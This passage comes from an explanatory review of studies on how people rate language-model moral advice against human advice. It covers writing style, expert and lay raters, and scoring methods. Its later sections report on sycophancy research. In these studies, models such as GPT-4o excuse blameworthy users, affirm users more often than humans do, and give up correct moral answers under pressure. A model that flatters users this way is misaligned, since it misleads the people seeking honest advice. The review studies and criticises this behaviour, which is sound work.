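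Liew and colleagues' own survey gives weaker evidence that a language model's manner affects how moral people think it is. They asked 758 people to imagine seeking advice from a language model on everyday dilemmas. People who found such models more likeable and intelligent also thought them more moral. But each person answered all the questions in one sitting, and Liew and colleagues acknowledge that a general liking for chatbots could therefore have raised every answer.

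### Rewriting the same advice

A cleaner test keeps the verdict and reasons fixed and changes only the prose. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with *conversational receptiveness*, a way of writing that shows willingness to engage with another person's view. A receptive writer hedges claims, stresses points of agreement, acknowledges the other side and phrases things positively, and can do so while disagreeing.

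The researchers took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept those where the top-ranked comment said yes. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, rewrote the human comments to be more receptive without changing the verdict. Models also rewrote their own replies. Then 200 US participants each read five posts, with the original and rewritten replies shown side by side, unlabelled.

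| Effect of the rewriting | Human comments | Model replies |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, on a scale from 1 to 7 | +1.50 | +0.13 |
| Which reply the asker would listen to (−2 original, +2 rewrite) | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Whose advice the participant would rather seek (same scale) | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Length | +6.5 words | −0.6 words |

A gain of 1.5 points is very large for this field. Without labels, GPT-4's lead over Appiah was 0.11 points on a scale of the same length. Extra words don't account for it. Isley and colleagues fitted the line

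gain in rating = α + β × (extra words),

in which α is the expected gain when both versions have the same number of words. For the quality of human comments, α was 1.51. Sympathy for the asker doesn't account for it either, because participants who thought the asker was in the wrong gave the rewritten comments an even larger advantage, 1.66 points.

The model replies gained little from the rewrite, probably because they were already more receptive than the human comments, by 1.4 standard deviations. Across all 100 posts, the preference for the rewrite on the "listen" question fell by 0.35 points for each standard deviation of receptiveness in the original. Multiplying 0.35 by 1.4 gives 0.49 points, about two thirds of the 0.76-point gap between human and model replies on that question. This estimate is rough because the 0.35 figure comes from human and model replies together, so it partly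 reflects other differences between them.

Style can change ratings a great deal, at least when the human writing is blunt. One comment in the collection tells a parent to "Grow up and be a damn parent." Appiah doesn't write like that, so rewriting his advice would presumably raise its ratings much less. Isley and colleagues note that their rewrites may have been more fluent as well as more receptive. Their participants never compared a rewritten human comment with a model's reply to the same post, so the experiment can't show whether more receptive writing would have closed the gap in ratings.

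The second study in *When AI Gives Advice* comes closer to that comparison, though its topic is self-discipline. A language model edited top-rated forum comments and GPT-4o's replies to the same 25 posts, and 49 people with advice-giving jobs ranked the results. The edited human comments came first for overall quality, but GPT-4o's edited replies moved ahead of them when raters ranked long-term benefit. The researchers had told the model to find and fix gaps, and the average human comment grew from 113 words to 317, so the overall ranking is not strong evidence that human advice mainly lacks polish. Human comments edited instead to follow experts' suggestions stayed at about 120 words and came last. Added substance, or at least added length, probably explains part of the longer comments' high ranking.

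In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers on average found a model's paraphrases of scientific texts clearer and more exciting than the human originals. They disagreed about which were more trustworthy and authentic, with some clearly favouring the human texts and others the paraphrases.

### Where style becomes substance

Raters who prefer well-written advice may still be judging its quality. Clear writing is part of good advice, because someone in trouble has to understand a recommendation before acting on it. Careful wording can also carry moral content. "You were wrong to read her messages, though I can see why you were frightened" includes a consideration that "You were wrong" leaves out, so a rater who prefers it is responding to more than tone. Isley's participants predicted that the askers would be more likely to listen to the receptive versions. If they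 were right, a receptive style makes advice more effective, but nobody checked with the askers.

Models don't keep tone and judgement separate either. Isley and colleagues described the same quarrels to models twice, once in the asker's own words and once in the third person, and compared how the models assigned blame. A score of 0.5 means that having the asker tell the story made no difference overall, and a higher score means that the model went easier on askers who told it themselves. Instructing the models to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54, so the instruction changed some verdicts as well as the tone. When each model wrote its judgement first and then rephrased it, the scores stayed at 0.48 and 0.50.

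A model's moral language can also be more sophisticated than its reasoning. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examines 13 models using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, the highest of which appeal to general principles. All 13 mostly wrote justifications at the top two stages, while people's answers are distributed very differently. Some models gave these justifications for choices typical of much lower stages. A rater who saw only the justification would overestimate the reasoning behind the choice.

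### An experiment that could separate them

A two-by-two experiment would measure the effects of content and style at once. For each dilemma, researchers would reduce one human answer and one model answer to a list of the verdict and reasons, because a model asked to write in a different style may also change its advice. Writers would then turn each list into prose twice, once in the human's style and once in the model's, and independent readers would check that no reason had been added or lost. Blind raters would score all four versions.

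The table shows five possible results, with invented average scores on a scale from 1 to 7. An ordinary experiment, which compares only the first and last columns, would find the same 0.6-point lead for the model in all five cases.

| What drives the lead | Human content, human style | Human content, model style | Model content, human style | Model content, model style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
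| Content only | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Some of each | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Style hiding weaker content | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Only the combination | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The effect of style is the average gain from switching to the model's style while the content stays the same. The effect of content is the average gain from switching to the model's content while the style stays the same. The two add up to the ordinary lead. In the fourth row, style adds 0.9 and content subtracts 0.3, so the model's advice was rated higher even though the human's content was better. The third and fifth rows both have effects of 0.3 for style and 0.3 for content, although their scores differ, so the analyst has to look at all four scores as well as the averages. In the fifth row, the model's style raises ratings only when paired with the model's content, as might happen if formal prose suits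 abstract principles but sounds insincere around a personal anecdote.

Existing studies fill in parts of this table with different writers. Isley and colleagues roughly compared the first two columns and found that style made a large difference for blunt forum comments, which rules out "content only" for writers of that kind. The Wharton pilot roughly compared the first and third columns for Appiah and found equal scores, which best fits "style only" and "only the combination". Howe's length-matched survey compared the first and last columns for a mix of columnists, and GPT-4 won easily. These results can't be subtracted from one another because the human writers, models and scales all differ. None of the three studies includes Appiah's reasons in GPT-4's default prose, which would be easy to produce and would show whether his writing style lowered his scores.

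## Do trained ethicists rate the answers as laypeople do?

In the few experiments where trained ethicists and laypeople judged the same kind of answer, the two groups ranked the sources similarly. But very few ethicists took part; the expert panel in Meincke and colleagues' pilot, for example, had only 17 members. Philosophers have more often written the answers or the scoring criteria, while laypeople or a language model did the judging.

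### What an expert might notice

A well-written answer can have faults that take some training to spot. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy or equivalent experience, nearly two thirds of them with doctorates. For each of 1,000 dilemmas, one expert listed at least 20 things that good reasoning should include or avoid, and weighted each from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed the list. The lists contain 23,018 criteria in total.

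A language model, GPT-oss-120b, then checked how many of the criteria 14 models met on 500 of the dilemmas. It mainly checked the "thinking" that a model writes before its final answer, which users may see only in summary. Three of the failures show what an expert might catch:

- *An overlooked consideration.* In a dilemma about using AI for mental health assistance, Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the patients.
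- *A missing inference.* In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not see that students who rely on a tutor may stop thinking for themselves and so do worse in their next tournament. GPT-5-mini made the connection.
- *False balance.* Claude Opus 4.1 planned a "balanced analysis" of several ethical frameworks but proposed nothing. A much smaller model, Qwen3-30B, listed possible solutions and their consequences.

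Lay raters may well reward false balance, because an answer that lists both sides looks careful even when one side is much stronger. Howe and colleagues' raters chose GPT-4's advice as the more balanced about three-quarters of the time.

On average, the models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding illegal or harmful advice, but only 53% of those about identifying what matters and 48% of those about weighing considerations logically. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for logic, but the scores it lists for the 14 models average 48%.)

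Chiu and colleagues also checked whether the models that do well on philosophers' criteria are the ones the public likes. They compared the scores with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two models' replies on any subject, and with tests of maths, coding and general knowledge. All the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.22, which suggests little connection, but 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Most Arena users also aren't asking about ethics.

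### Are the philosophers' criteria fair?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, attribute the low scores mostly to the test's design. The philosophers had listed everything that could matter in a case, while the models had written ordinary analyses, which can't sensibly mention everything. Zhu and Lazar then asked the models to list criteria for 100 cases, as the philosophers had. The lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had listed. The same models' ordinary analyses had scored 68% to 72%.

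They also had GPT-5.4 check the philosophers' criteria against *MoReBench*'s own rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 proposed new wording for the criteria that broke the rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models rewrote 44% of the 11,450 criteria, which raised the average score from 71 to 89.

Part of this argument is convincing. Many of the original criteria combined two demands, so an answer could raise the right point and still fail. But the rewritten test is much easier. Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89 on it and GPT-5.4 scored 90, so the test barely separates weak models from strong ones. Listing considerations is also easier than weighing them, and Zhu and Lazar accept that these are different tasks.

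Zhu and Lazar took the 100 cases where the philosophers' lists seemed to contain the most points missing from the models' lists. Points that only philosophers raised were more often about effects on someone's career or reputation, or on institutions, while those found only in the models' lists were more often general advice on reasoning, such as separating facts from assumptions. Deception also came up far more often in the models' lists. A model sorted the points, so the counts are approximate, but they suggest that philosophers attend more to what is at stake in a particular case.

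Zhu and Lazar add that nobody can interpret a score of 60% without knowing how humans would score on the same task. *MoReBench* provides a partial comparison. Experts wrote the best answers they could, of about 500 words, to 30 of the dilemmas, and averaged 0.53 out of 1. A different group of experts argued for the opposite conclusions and averaged 0.55. The criteria therefore don't seem to favour one verdict, and even a good expert answer leaves out much of what other experts would have listed.

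### Philosophers write and laypeople judge

Kilov and colleagues compared models with both the public and professional philosophers, and split moral reasoning into five tasks. For each dilemma, the writer had to:

1. find the morally relevant features;
2. weigh their importance;
3. give the reasons why each one matters;
4. combine the reasons into a conclusion;
5. say what further information would help.

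The researchers tested six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. In each experiment, 22 people wrote the lay answers, and the researchers kept the best of four to six answers to each dilemma.

The first experiment used 12 published dilemmas, which may have been in the models' training data and contained few irrelevant details. For the second experiment, the researchers took 30 unpublished stories and had GPT-4o rewrite them to remove morally loaded words and hide the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. An independent moral philosopher picked the best 12. The researchers also recruited 12 academic philosophers through their own networks and kept the best of three answers to each dilemma.

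Laypeople judged all the answers, 590 in the first experiment and 586 in the second. Each compared five pairs of answers and said which "participant" had done better on each task.

### How the Bradley–Terry model turns choices into scores

When raters only ever see two answers at a time, researchers need a way to place all the writers on one scale. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each writer a strength and assumes that the difference in strength determines how often one beats the other. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

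P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

If 60 out of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the difference in strength is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Only differences in strength matter, so the analyst can set B's strength at 0 and A's at 0.41.

The model becomes useful with a third answer. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer C to B, C's strength is 0.85. The formula then predicts that A would beat C about 39% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. With many answers, a computer finds the strengths that best fit all the choices. No set of strengths can represent raters preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

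Kilov and colleagues set the public's score at 0, so a positive score means that raters would choose the model over the public more than half the time. At GPT-4o's best score, 0.33, raters would choose it in 58% of comparisons with the public.

### Where the models beat the public and where they fell short

The table converts the scores into the share of comparisons each model would win against the lay answers. It lists only statistically reliable differences.

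| Task | Published dilemmas | New dilemmas with buried facts |
|---|---|---|
| Finding relevant features | GPT-4o 58%, o1 56%, DeepSeek V3 54%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 53% | DeepSeek V3 47%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 45%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41% |
| Weighing them | GPT-4o 57%, o1 56%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 54% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 46%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 42% |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o 54% | None |
| Reaching a conclusion | Llama 3.3 55% | None |
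| Asking for missing information | DeepSeek V3 55%, Llama 3.3 55%, GPT-4o 54%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 54% | Gemini 1.5 Flash ahead |

On the new dilemmas, GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as the public at finding the relevant facts, and the other three models did worse. The models still gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people did.

Even the largest of these gaps is modest, and the buried facts may not explain all of the change. The second experiment also used different lay writers and mostly British raters instead of mostly North American ones. Because the scores are relative to the public, better lay answers would lower every model's score.

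Philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five tasks. Kilov and colleagues, who had expected them to do better, take this to mean that the lay writers reasoned about as well as the philosophers. Another possible explanation is that the philosophers' answers were better and the lay raters couldn't tell. We can't tell which explanation is right from this experiment, because no ethicist judged the answers.

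The lay raters did not agree strongly with one another either. For a given pair and task, an average of 72% to 73% sided with the majority. If eight raters guessed at random, the larger side would contain about 64% of them on average.

### Newer models and buried facts

All six of those models are now old, and one of the researchers, the philosopher Seth Lazar, revised the conclusion in July 2026. Lazar writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that models are now better than humans, including philosophers, at identifying the morally relevant features of a written case, and that irrelevant detail no longer misleads them. Lazar also thinks 12 dilemmas were too few, and distrusts lay raters' choices between two answers because length and style often sway the raters.

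The new experiment therefore uses no human raters. Lazar's team generated more than 4,000 cases automatically and kept 1,000. They asked each model to list the relevant features of a case, then asked again after adding irrelevant detail, a surrounding chat transcript or deliberate distractions. The two lists largely matched, except for a very small model, whose lists differed greatly.

This is good evidence that irrelevant detail no longer distracts strong models, at least in writing. It is weaker evidence that they identify the right considerations, because the test compares each model with itself. A model that left the patients out of its answers to both versions of a case would still be consistent. Testing the claim that models beat philosophers requires comparing their answers with philosophers' own. Lazar acknowledges that the test may be too easy to separate good models from better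 ones.

### Specialists and laypeople judge the same proposals

Most of the dilemmas in these experiments offer two options, but a good adviser will often think of a third. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, tested how well people and models do this. For each dilemma, a writer wrote two proposals of about 25 words. One was a compromise that kept something important from both options. The other was a reframing that changed the conflict itself, for example by bringing in a principle or person that neither option considered.

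The human writers were graduate students or had graduate degrees, and the researchers supervised them to make sure they didn't use AI. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B.

Two groups then judged the ethics of the reframings. Sixty-one lay raters, all with university degrees, chose the more morally acceptable of two proposals. Three philosophy specialists used checklists they had written, based on duties, consequences and virtues. One checklist question was whether the proposal sacrificed somebody's basic rights for a greater benefit.

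| Who wrote the reframing | Lay raters: comparisons won on moral acceptability | Specialists: ethics score out of 100 | Lay raters: comparisons won on feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 89 | 44% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 54% | 84 | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 83 | 59% |
| Human writers | 28% | 74 | 43% |

The specialists and the lay raters ranked the four sources in the same order, with GPT-5 first and the human writers last. This is the clearest sign so far that people with philosophical training share the public's preference for model answers. The order of the two middle models could easily be chance, but both groups rated the human writers clearly below all three models.

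When lay raters judged whether the proposals would work in practice, GPT-5's lost their lead and did no better than the human reframings, while Claude's did best. The specialists' checklists didn't cover feasibility, so a specialist could give full marks to a plan that nobody could carry out.

The humans in this comparison were not ethicists. They aimed to cover at least 15 dilemmas in about two hours, which left about eight minutes per dilemma to write both proposals, and many were probably writing in a second language. Hurried 25-word proposals are weak evidence of what a thoughtful adviser can do.

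The human proposals did much better when people had to say what should be done. In another part of the study, five people judged each dilemma, choosing among the two original options, a compromise and a reframing. They picked the compromise or the reframing 60% of the time when a human had written them and 62% when GPT-5 had. For fifteen language models, the figures were 41% and 82%. The human and GPT-5 proposals belonged to different dilemmas, so favouritism may not fully explain the models' gap, but people's choices barely differed between the same two sets. The models' gap is a concern for research that uses a language model as the judge, as Chiu and colleagues and Zhu and Lazar did.

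### Medical ethics

BMJ's *Meet your new medical ethicist* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 gave answers close to those of experienced medical ethicists on a test that asks for the best and worst response to a situation. It beat most of the fourth-year medical students and most of the doctors on the author's remedial ethics course. The author, who knew that ChatGPT had written the reasons for its answers, found them generally sound.

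A test like this needs experts who agree on the answers. In BMJ's *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics* (2026), four professors answered a scenario about a relative who wants confidential information. All four chose the same best response, as did ChatGPT 5.2, but the professors named three different responses as the worst, so the author dropped the scenario. A test built this way only measures how well a model does on questions that experts agree on.

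Practising doctors often disagree about medical ethics. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, 12 physicians each answered about 125 questions from a set of 1,248 that three language models had written. Two physicians gave the same answer 56% of the time, about as often as a physician and a model did (58%). The models agreed with one another 77% of the time. On questions like these, a model's agreement or disagreement with one expert is weak evidence of how good its answer is.

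Experts can also approve of a model's help and still object to letting it decide. A physician, an ethicist and a medical student tried five chatbots on three clinical scenarios, including one about withdrawing care. According to the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *Putting AI to the Test*, they found the chatbots valuable but incapable of making independent ethical decisions.

### Are ethicists the better judges?

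If experts and laypeople disagreed about an answer, it would be natural to trust the experts. The philosopher Peter Singer defended a version of this view in *Moral Experts* (1972). He argued that someone who is trained to spot bad arguments, understands moral concepts and has time to think and gather facts should reach sounder conclusions than someone without these advantages.

The best-known evidence against the idea that philosophical training makes moral judgments more reliable comes from a 2012 study by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman. They gave professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities the same moral scenarios in different orders. Order shouldn't matter, but people are less willing to divert a runaway trolley if they have just considered pushing a man off a footbridge. The order shifted the philosophers' answers about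 as much as everybody else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which says that causing harm as a side effect can be permissible when causing it as a means is not.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested several possible defences in 2015. Making some participants wait and think about other ways of describing the case made no difference. Nor did it matter whether philosophers said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue. Philosophers were also as sensitive as other academics to whether a choice was described as lives saved or lives lost.

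Regina Rini replied in *How Not to Test for Philosophical Expertise* (2015) that the experiments used cases and principles that philosophers already knew. She argued that the comparison is unfair because a professor who has taught the trolley problem for years is doing a different task from someone meeting it for the first time. This complaint is reasonable, but one would expect familiarity to make the professor's answers steadier, and it didn't.

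Later evidence is slightly more favourable to the experts. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann (2022) tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists also showed some of these biases, but had a small advantage in some cases. Horvath and Wiegmann concluded that this was not enough to support the usual defence of philosophers' intuitions.

A better reply here is that these experiments measured verdicts, whereas an expert rater mostly has to judge reasons. The philosopher Julia Driver distinguishes expertise in moral judgement, in moral practice and in moral analysis. A philosopher's verdict on the footbridge problem might be as easy to shift as anyone's, but they might still be much quicker to notice that an answer leaves out the patients.

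Some evidence from *MoReBench* fits this. Two experts who independently checked whether answers met particular criteria agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Checking criteria is a narrower task than judging which answer is best, and experts may be more reliable at it. The Wharton pilot instead asked its experts to rate overall usefulness, which requires little of this skill.

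Researchers could test whether ethicists notice more than laypeople do. They could remove a key consideration from some good answers and break an inference in others, then have both groups rate the intact and damaged versions without knowing which was which. If ethicists marked the damaged answers down more than laypeople did, their ratings would deserve more weight. Much of the material already exists. The experts who tested *MoReBench*'s criteria wrote deliberately poor and middling answers as well as good ones, and the three kinds received significantly different scores under those criteria. Laypeople could rate the same answers, and so could ethicists who had no part in writing them.

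## Is advice that people rate higher more likely to be correct?

We can't tell from the best-known studies, because the researchers measured only raters' opinions of the advice. The Decoder reported that GPT-4o's advice scored higher than Appiah's on being "morally correct", but this was a questionnaire rating, like its higher score for thoughtfulness. Dillion and colleagues claim only "perceived moral expertise" in their title, though according to Scientific American, they wrote in the preprint that language models had in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning.

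Meincke and colleagues also treat perceived quality as actual quality. They first write that people perceived GPT-4's advice as being of expert quality, and a paragraph later that their results affirm that AI can deliver advice of expert quality. Aharoni and colleagues are more careful, and warn that a language model may produce what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is persuasive talk with no regard for whether it is true. Their example is the lawyers who filed court briefs that they presumably thought were good, but that cited cases a language model had invented.

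### What could count as correct

The simplest test of whether advice is correct is to use cases on which nearly everyone agrees. An answer that approves of the armed robbery in Aharoni's study is wrong, whatever raters think of its prose. But people seldom need advice on such cases, and any competent writer gets them right. This test can catch gross failures, but it can't rank GPT-4's explanation against the student's, because both condemned the robbery.

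For harder cases, researchers often use a community's verdict as the standard for correctness. On the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, other users vote on who was to blame. The voters hear one side of the story and mostly share one culture. Maier and colleagues add that Reddit's norm is to be argumentative, which could make its users harsher than most people. Kilov and colleagues object to using popular verdicts as the standard at all. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. Similarly, a model that predicts popular moral verdicts may have learned popular moral errors.

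Expert criteria such as those in *MoReBench* avoid some of this, but philosophers disagree and list far more considerations than a good answer can mention.

Moral advice can be tested for consistency without an answer key. If a model changes its verdict when only irrelevant details change, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, although the test can't show which. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers flipped models' verdicts by rewording cases without altering their moral content. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used 1,591 pairs of stories that tell the same quarrel from opposite sides. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, told both parties that they were not at fault in 25% of the pairs. Some of those answers may be right, because sometimes nobody is to blame. The bigger weakness of this test is that an adviser can be consistent and still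 often wrong, for example by always siding with parents against their children.

Finally, researchers can check the factual claims in the advice, such as whether a relative can contest a will. These questions have clear answers, and raters rarely look them up. But facts settle only part of a dilemma, and the most important ones are often predictions that nobody can look up, such as how the doctor in Appiah's column will react on learning about the trust fund.

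All five standards are better at showing that advice is wrong than that it is right. Being able to identify errors is enough to test whether highly rated advice contains fewer of them.

### When a crowd of raters gets it right

Many raters can be more reliable than any one of them. Suppose one of two answers really is better, and 11 raters each pick it 60% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that at least six of them pick it is

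P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.75,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of 11. The majority is right about 75% of the time, although each rater is right only 60% of the time. With 101 raters, the figure is 98%. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, named after the 18th-century French mathematician who proved it. It also works in reverse. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 25% of the time and a majority of 101 only 2%.

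The theorem assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. In these experiments they all read the same two texts, so whatever misleads one of them is likely to mislead the others. Suppose raters are still right 60% of the time on average, but unevenly. In 70 dilemmas out of 100, each rater picks the better answer 75% of the time. In the other 30, the worse answer is more flattering or more fluent, and each rater picks the better one only 25% of the time. The average is still 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6, but the crowd does much worse:

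| Number of raters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared cue on 30 dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 70% |

When raters rely on a shared cue, adding more of them beyond the first dozen or so only makes the crowd more certain, including about the 30 dilemmas it gets wrong. On those, about three-quarters of raters prefer the worse answer, roughly the same share that chose GPT-4 over the columnists in Howe and colleagues' length-matched survey. A preference of that size therefore doesn't prove that the advice is better. If every rater picked the more fluent answer, a thousand raters would provide no more information than one.

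Raters may be responding to fluency, as the critique in *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* suggests. They are also not independent of the model, because developers train models on choices made by people much like them. Appiah thinks the model whose advice was compared with his was giving the "cultural average". If the public has a moral blind spot, a model trained this way will probably reproduce it, and raters will approve of the result.

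For ratings to show whether advice is correct, raters must also be judging its correctness. Raters who score how useful an answer would be to a letter writer may agree perfectly on their scores without assessing whether the advice is right.

### Flattering answers that the forum would call wrong

Flattery is the shared cue with the best evidence. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often models flatter people who ask for advice and what those people think of it. *Science* published an expanded version with a third experiment in 2026.

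Researchers first counted how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The three sets of prompts were 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where voters had blamed the writer of each post, and 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

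The models sided with the writers of the Reddit posts in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder describes a post whose writer had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted reply said that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home from such parks. GPT-4o excused the writer and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

The main result is that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, but it is unclear whether this is a relative increase or a gap in percentage points. On the general requests, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the paper reports the models' rate as "48% higher". That would be 58% as a relative increase or 87% as a gap in percentage points. Percentage points seem more likely, because the paper also reports the 51% for the Reddit posts as a difference from humans, whose rate there was zero by definition, and a relative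 increase from zero is undefined.

The rates also exclude replies that took no clear side. The typical model explicitly endorsed or rejected the action for only about 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. It endorsed 47% of those, or roughly one in ten of all the harmful statements. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings hold when they count implicit approval too.

Maier and colleagues doubted the comparison with Reddit, so they used the same prompts to score their own chats about the donation to the malaria charity, where the human advisers were ordinary participants. ChatGPT-5.5 explicitly or implicitly affirmed the user's plan in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for the human advisers, so the way people talk on Reddit alone doesn't explain the gap.

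The model's own answers also differed between settings. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the £97, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In the chats where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' average. A consistency test can't show whether this was flattery or good advice that allowed for what the user could afford.

### What people thought of the flattery

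Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels, as the person whom Reddit voters had blamed but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the voters. The researchers also varied how human the reply sounded in the first experiment, and whether they attributed it to a person or an AI in the second. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical model for eight rounds.

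The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after flattery than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Imagined quarrel, style varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use this adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

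In the first two experiments, people rated the reply that was wrong by the community's standard higher in quality. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models only echoed their views. So people can rate advice as fair when they have heard only their own side of the story.

The third experiment provides weaker evidence on this point because nobody had judged who was right in the participants' real conflicts. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case the flattering model was also correct.

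Every reply in these experiments either endorsed or criticised the user. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because people tended to read them as approval. Without that comparison, the experiments can't show whether flattery raises ratings or criticism lowers them.

### Do people reward flattery or punish criticism?

Naveed and Fain's experiment partly answers this question. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one to be gently supportive, and one to agree with almost everything. The fourth got no instructions beyond the default. All four scored 53% to 54% on neutral knowledge questions, but they differed when a simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions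 and rated it on five-point scales.

| Version | Accuracy after repeated pressure | Told both sides of a quarrel they were not at fault | Rating for respect, against the accurate version | Rating for satisfaction, against the accurate version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 82% | 19% | – | – |
| Default | 60% | 25% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Supportive | 45% | 41% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Always agrees | 9% | 63% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

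Naveed and Fain found that people gave the most reliable version of the model the lowest ratings. They found no significant difference among the other three, which included the default and a version that gave in to nearly every false claim. People rated the models after conversations about policy, and the study did not measure accuracy in those conversations, so the result doesn't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. It also doesn't show whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the most reliable version expressed it.

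In a larger experiment, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*) found something similar. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing, forecasting and sharing money with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some after chatting with an ordinary model, and some after chatting with a model told to be more flattering. People rated the more flattering model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

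The two results fit Cheng's if ratings rise steeply between criticism and mild approval, then level off or fall. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which did include a neutral AI, supports this. In that three-week experiment, 1,364 people discussed personal topics with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. Compared with the neutral AI, the flattering one slightly narrowed the gap between people's inclination to ask an AI for advice and their inclination to ask friends or family (d = 0.19). The effect came largely from people feeling understood, not from their becoming more certain.

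If this is right, ratings are least reliable when the correct advice is unwelcome. When someone describes a quarrel in which they behaved well, an honest adviser and a flatterer will both tell them so, and both will get high ratings. The two give different advice only to people who behaved badly, who most need an honest adviser.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reexamined three collections of human choices between chatbot replies, of the kind developers use for training. The replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest when the user deserved agreement.

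### Models that change their moral answers

Raters normally see one answer to one version of a question, so they can't tell whether the model would have given the opposite answer to a user who phrased it differently. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested how easily models switch answers.

Researchers gave nine models, from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two options. The moral questions and their official answers came from a benchmark called ETHICS. The models first answered every question without a note, then again with a note above it claiming that experts, or most people, endorsed one of the options. The note gave no reasons, came in three strengths, and pointed either towards the official answer or away from it. The researchers also repeated everything with two extra instructions, one to reason before answering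 and one to ignore outside opinion unless the evidence supported it. That makes 36 conditions for each of 3,000 questions and nine models, or 972,000 responses.

Two rates describe how a model reacts. The *harmful compliance rate* (HCR) is the share of its initially correct answers that it abandons when the note points the wrong way. The *beneficial compliance rate* (BCR) is the share of its initially wrong answers that it corrects when the note points the right way. Their ratio is the *compliance asymmetry*:

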